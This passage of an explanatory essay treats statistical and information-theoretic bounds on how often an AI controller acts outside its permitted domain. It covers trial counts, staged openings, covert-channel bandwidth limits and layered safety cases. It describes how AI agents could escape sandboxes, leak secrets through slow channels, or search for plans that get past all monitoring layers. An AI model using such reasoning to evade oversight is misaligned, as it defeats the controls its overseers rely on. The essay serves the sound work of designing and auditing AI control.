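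The sum of the separate λs is still a safe upper bound, as it was for the devices behind the administrator's password, but it may be useless if the list is long. For the 400 variables, the sum is 0.08, which exceeds the owner's limit of 0.001 even though each λ is far below it.

### How many trials a bound takes

Instead of measuring λ, the owner could run the controller many times and see whether it ever acts outside the domain. If it does so with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no outside action in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. So after n runs with no outside action, the owner can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

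Certifying a rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials with no failures. If one trial fails, it takes about 4.7 million. At an hour per trial, a single controller would take 342 years to run 3 million trials, though 10,000 copies could finish in under two weeks.

Risk is harder to rule out over a long deployment. Suppose the owner tests the controller on 10,000 tasks without a failure, then deploys it for another 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate per task. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure during the deployment would be about 95%, so a clean test as long as the deployment can't rule out even a risk that high. To bring the bound on that chance down to 1%, the owner needs about 300 test tasks for every task in the deployment.

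Staging the openings takes fewer trials. If a path opens in one task out of 10,000, then 3 million ordinary tasks contain about 300 openings, and only those test whether the controller would use one. The owner could instead deliberately leave the maintenance account unlocked 300 times. If the controller never uses it, the rule of three puts its rate of use below 1%. Multiplying that by the one-in-10,000 chance of an opening gives the same bound of one in a million with a ten-thousandth of the trials. But the owner must know how often paths really open, the staged openings must look like the real ones to the controller, and the owner can't stage an opening that nobody has thought of.

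The bound applies only to the agent and conditions in the test. OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole runs. It also says evaluations are most useful when their runs resemble real use in kind and length. Millions of one-hour trials may reveal little about a controller that will run for a year, because some plans take weeks to produce results.

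A stronger model is a different agent, so its predecessor's clean record doesn't bound how often it will use outside paths. Extending the bound to the new model requires an additional claim, such as that it is no better at finding these paths and no more willing to use them. A developer that trained the new model to be more capable usually can't claim that it is no better at finding them.

### Limits that hold for any controller

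A few limits don't depend on how clever the agent is. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) asked how much a controller with a given amount of information about a system can do to it. They measured uncertainty by entropy. A system equally likely to be in any of 2ⁿ states has n bits of entropy, and a controller that forces it into one known state removes all n.

A controller can act blindly, as when somebody pulls a handbrake, or it can look at the system first. Touchette and Lloyd prove that looking helps by at most one bit for each bit of information gathered:

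reduction with looking ≤ largest reduction without looking + I,

where I is the number of bits the controller's observation provides about the system's state.

After the observation, the controller's uncertainty about the system is lower by I bits on average. Any action the controller then takes is equivalent to a blind action applied to the states that remain possible, so it removes no more uncertainty than the best blind action could.

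The building's 20 dampers illustrate this. Each is equally likely to be open or shut, and the controller's only command reverses a damper's position. If it can't see the dampers, reversing them leaves their positions as uncertain as before. If it can see five, it can set those five as it likes, but the chance that the other 15 all end up where it wants them is 1 in 32,768, and a more intelligent controller can't improve those odds. But if the command is "shut", the controller can shut all 20 without seeing any of them, so limiting its information no longer restrains it.

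In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd tested a case where the limit is more restrictive. They simulated chaotic systems, in which small errors grow at every step. In one, errors grew by a factor of about 1.5 per step, which implies that a controller can't keep the system within a range narrower than about 1.5 times its sensor's resolution. They measured the simulated controller's performance over about 10,000 trajectories, and it never beat the predicted limits. It came close to them with a coarse sensor but fell clearly short with a noisy one.

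Other limits of this type concern how well feedback can suppress disturbances. According to *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), the versions based on information theory hold for any controller that stabilizes the system and uses no knowledge of the future, including controllers that learn. This is not entirely reassuring for a leaky domain, because if even a perfect controller can't cancel every disturbance by acting inside the domain, a better controller may still gain by dealing with the source outside.

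Entropy is also a poor measure of harm. A controller that permanently shuts all the dampers removes as much uncertainty as one that permanently opens them all, even if only one of the two harms the tenants. Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting entropy, and that other applications may call for other measures.

One alternative is to count the outcomes an agent can choose between. In *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?*, Wentworth gives the agent a random goal and measures how much someone could learn about that goal from the outcome. He conjectured that observing n more bits would add at most n bits to this measure, but later found a counterexample, and he credits a commenter, Yair Halberstadt, with earlier attempts at one. In Wentworth's counterexample, a 50-bit password protects a channel that carries a million bits. An agent that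 knows the password can send all million bits, while one that has to guess it can send only about a billionth of a bit on average.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, but it shows that their bound may exclude very little. In their longer paper, they explain that the blind term must be the largest reduction from any starting distribution, including those in which the controller already knows part of the state. For a store of a million random bits behind the same password, one such distribution has the password already known, so a single blind action can overwrite the whole store. The blind term is therefore a million bits before the agent has observed anything. The real building has many such locks, so a few bits of the right information could give the controller thousands of devices.

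A weaker limit still holds despite the password example. An agent that hasn't observed k bits can guess them and act as if it had. The guess is right with probability 1/2^k, so observing the bits can raise the chance of success by a factor of at most 2^k. If the best blind plan for taking over the ventilation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of working, ten observed bits can raise this to about one in a billion at most. But forty bits, or five characters of ordinary computer text, are enough to make the limit useless. The limit could protect against a thermostat with one coarse sensor, but not against an agent that reads its messages.

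### Acceptable leaks in the 1985 criteria

Computer security has a precedent for setting limits by degree. In 1985 the US Defense Department published criteria for judging whether a computer system could be trusted with information classified at different levels. Programs in such a system can sometimes pass information to each other through covert channels, which are routes that the security policy forbids. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the criteria, sorts these channels by bandwidth, the rate at which they can carry information.

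A system that holds several levels of classified information shouldn't contain high-bandwidth channels, meaning those above 100 bits per second. Channels with a maximum below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most environments. Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second, so that its administrators can detect and correct a serious leak.

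The department accepted some leakage because closing these channels often slows the system for legitimate users, and because many slow channels are too deeply built into the design to remove. It based the figure of 100 on the approximate speed of many terminals of the time, not on an estimate of how much harm a given leak would do.

Even a slow channel can carry something valuable, so the limit makes more sense for large archives than for short secrets. At 1 bit per second, the 50-bit password would get out in less than a minute, and at one bit every ten seconds it would take just over eight minutes. Sending nearly 4 megabytes at 1 bit per second would take a year.

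The criteria avoid one of the mistakes described above because they grade a channel by its maximum bandwidth instead of its typical traffic. In the higher classes, the developer must search thoroughly for covert channels and measure or estimate each one's maximum bandwidth. The highest class also requires formal methods. The grade therefore still depends on how well the developer searches.

These limits concern information leaving a system and don't measure what a program would gain by sending it. A channel's bandwidth therefore corresponds more closely to an outbound path than to λ. For example, a single bit that tells an accomplice when to act could be worth more to an agent than a megabyte of records.

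### Numbers in safety cases for AI

A claim like the owner's would now belong in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "λ is below 0.001" is at most one premise in such an argument. The owner would also have to specify the version of the controller, the building, the connections it is allowed and the length of the deployment, and then defend the inference that a controller with a small λ will stay inside.

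No safety case published for an advanced AI system in 2025 or 2026 appears to state a numerical bound on path strength. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an "aspirational north star" and proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company acknowledges that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Margins are hard to set for the same reason, since the people writing the argument know least about the model it most needs to cover.

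By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, among other new processes. It bases its argument for safety on multiple layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm or raise an alarm. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, and since the Hugging Face attack it no longer relies on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

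Testing layers separately appears to reduce the number of trials needed to support a very low failure rate. If three layers each miss one dangerous attempt in a hundred, and they fail independently, only one attempt in a million gets past all three. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a miss on each layer would support the one-in-a-hundred figures, so 900 trials would seem to support a rate that would otherwise take 3 million.

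The multiplication is reasonable for accidents but not for an agent that chooses its attempts. Even if the one-in-a-million figure is exactly right for random attempts, an agent with 20 bits of search can find a plan that gets past all three layers and use it every time.

The layers may also weaken together as the agent changes. OpenAI says that a model is easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. If a monitor misses 1% of attempts by such a model, that figure may not hold for a successor that doesn't state its plans. The successor may also be better at escaping the sandbox, which would make two of the three numbers wrong at once.
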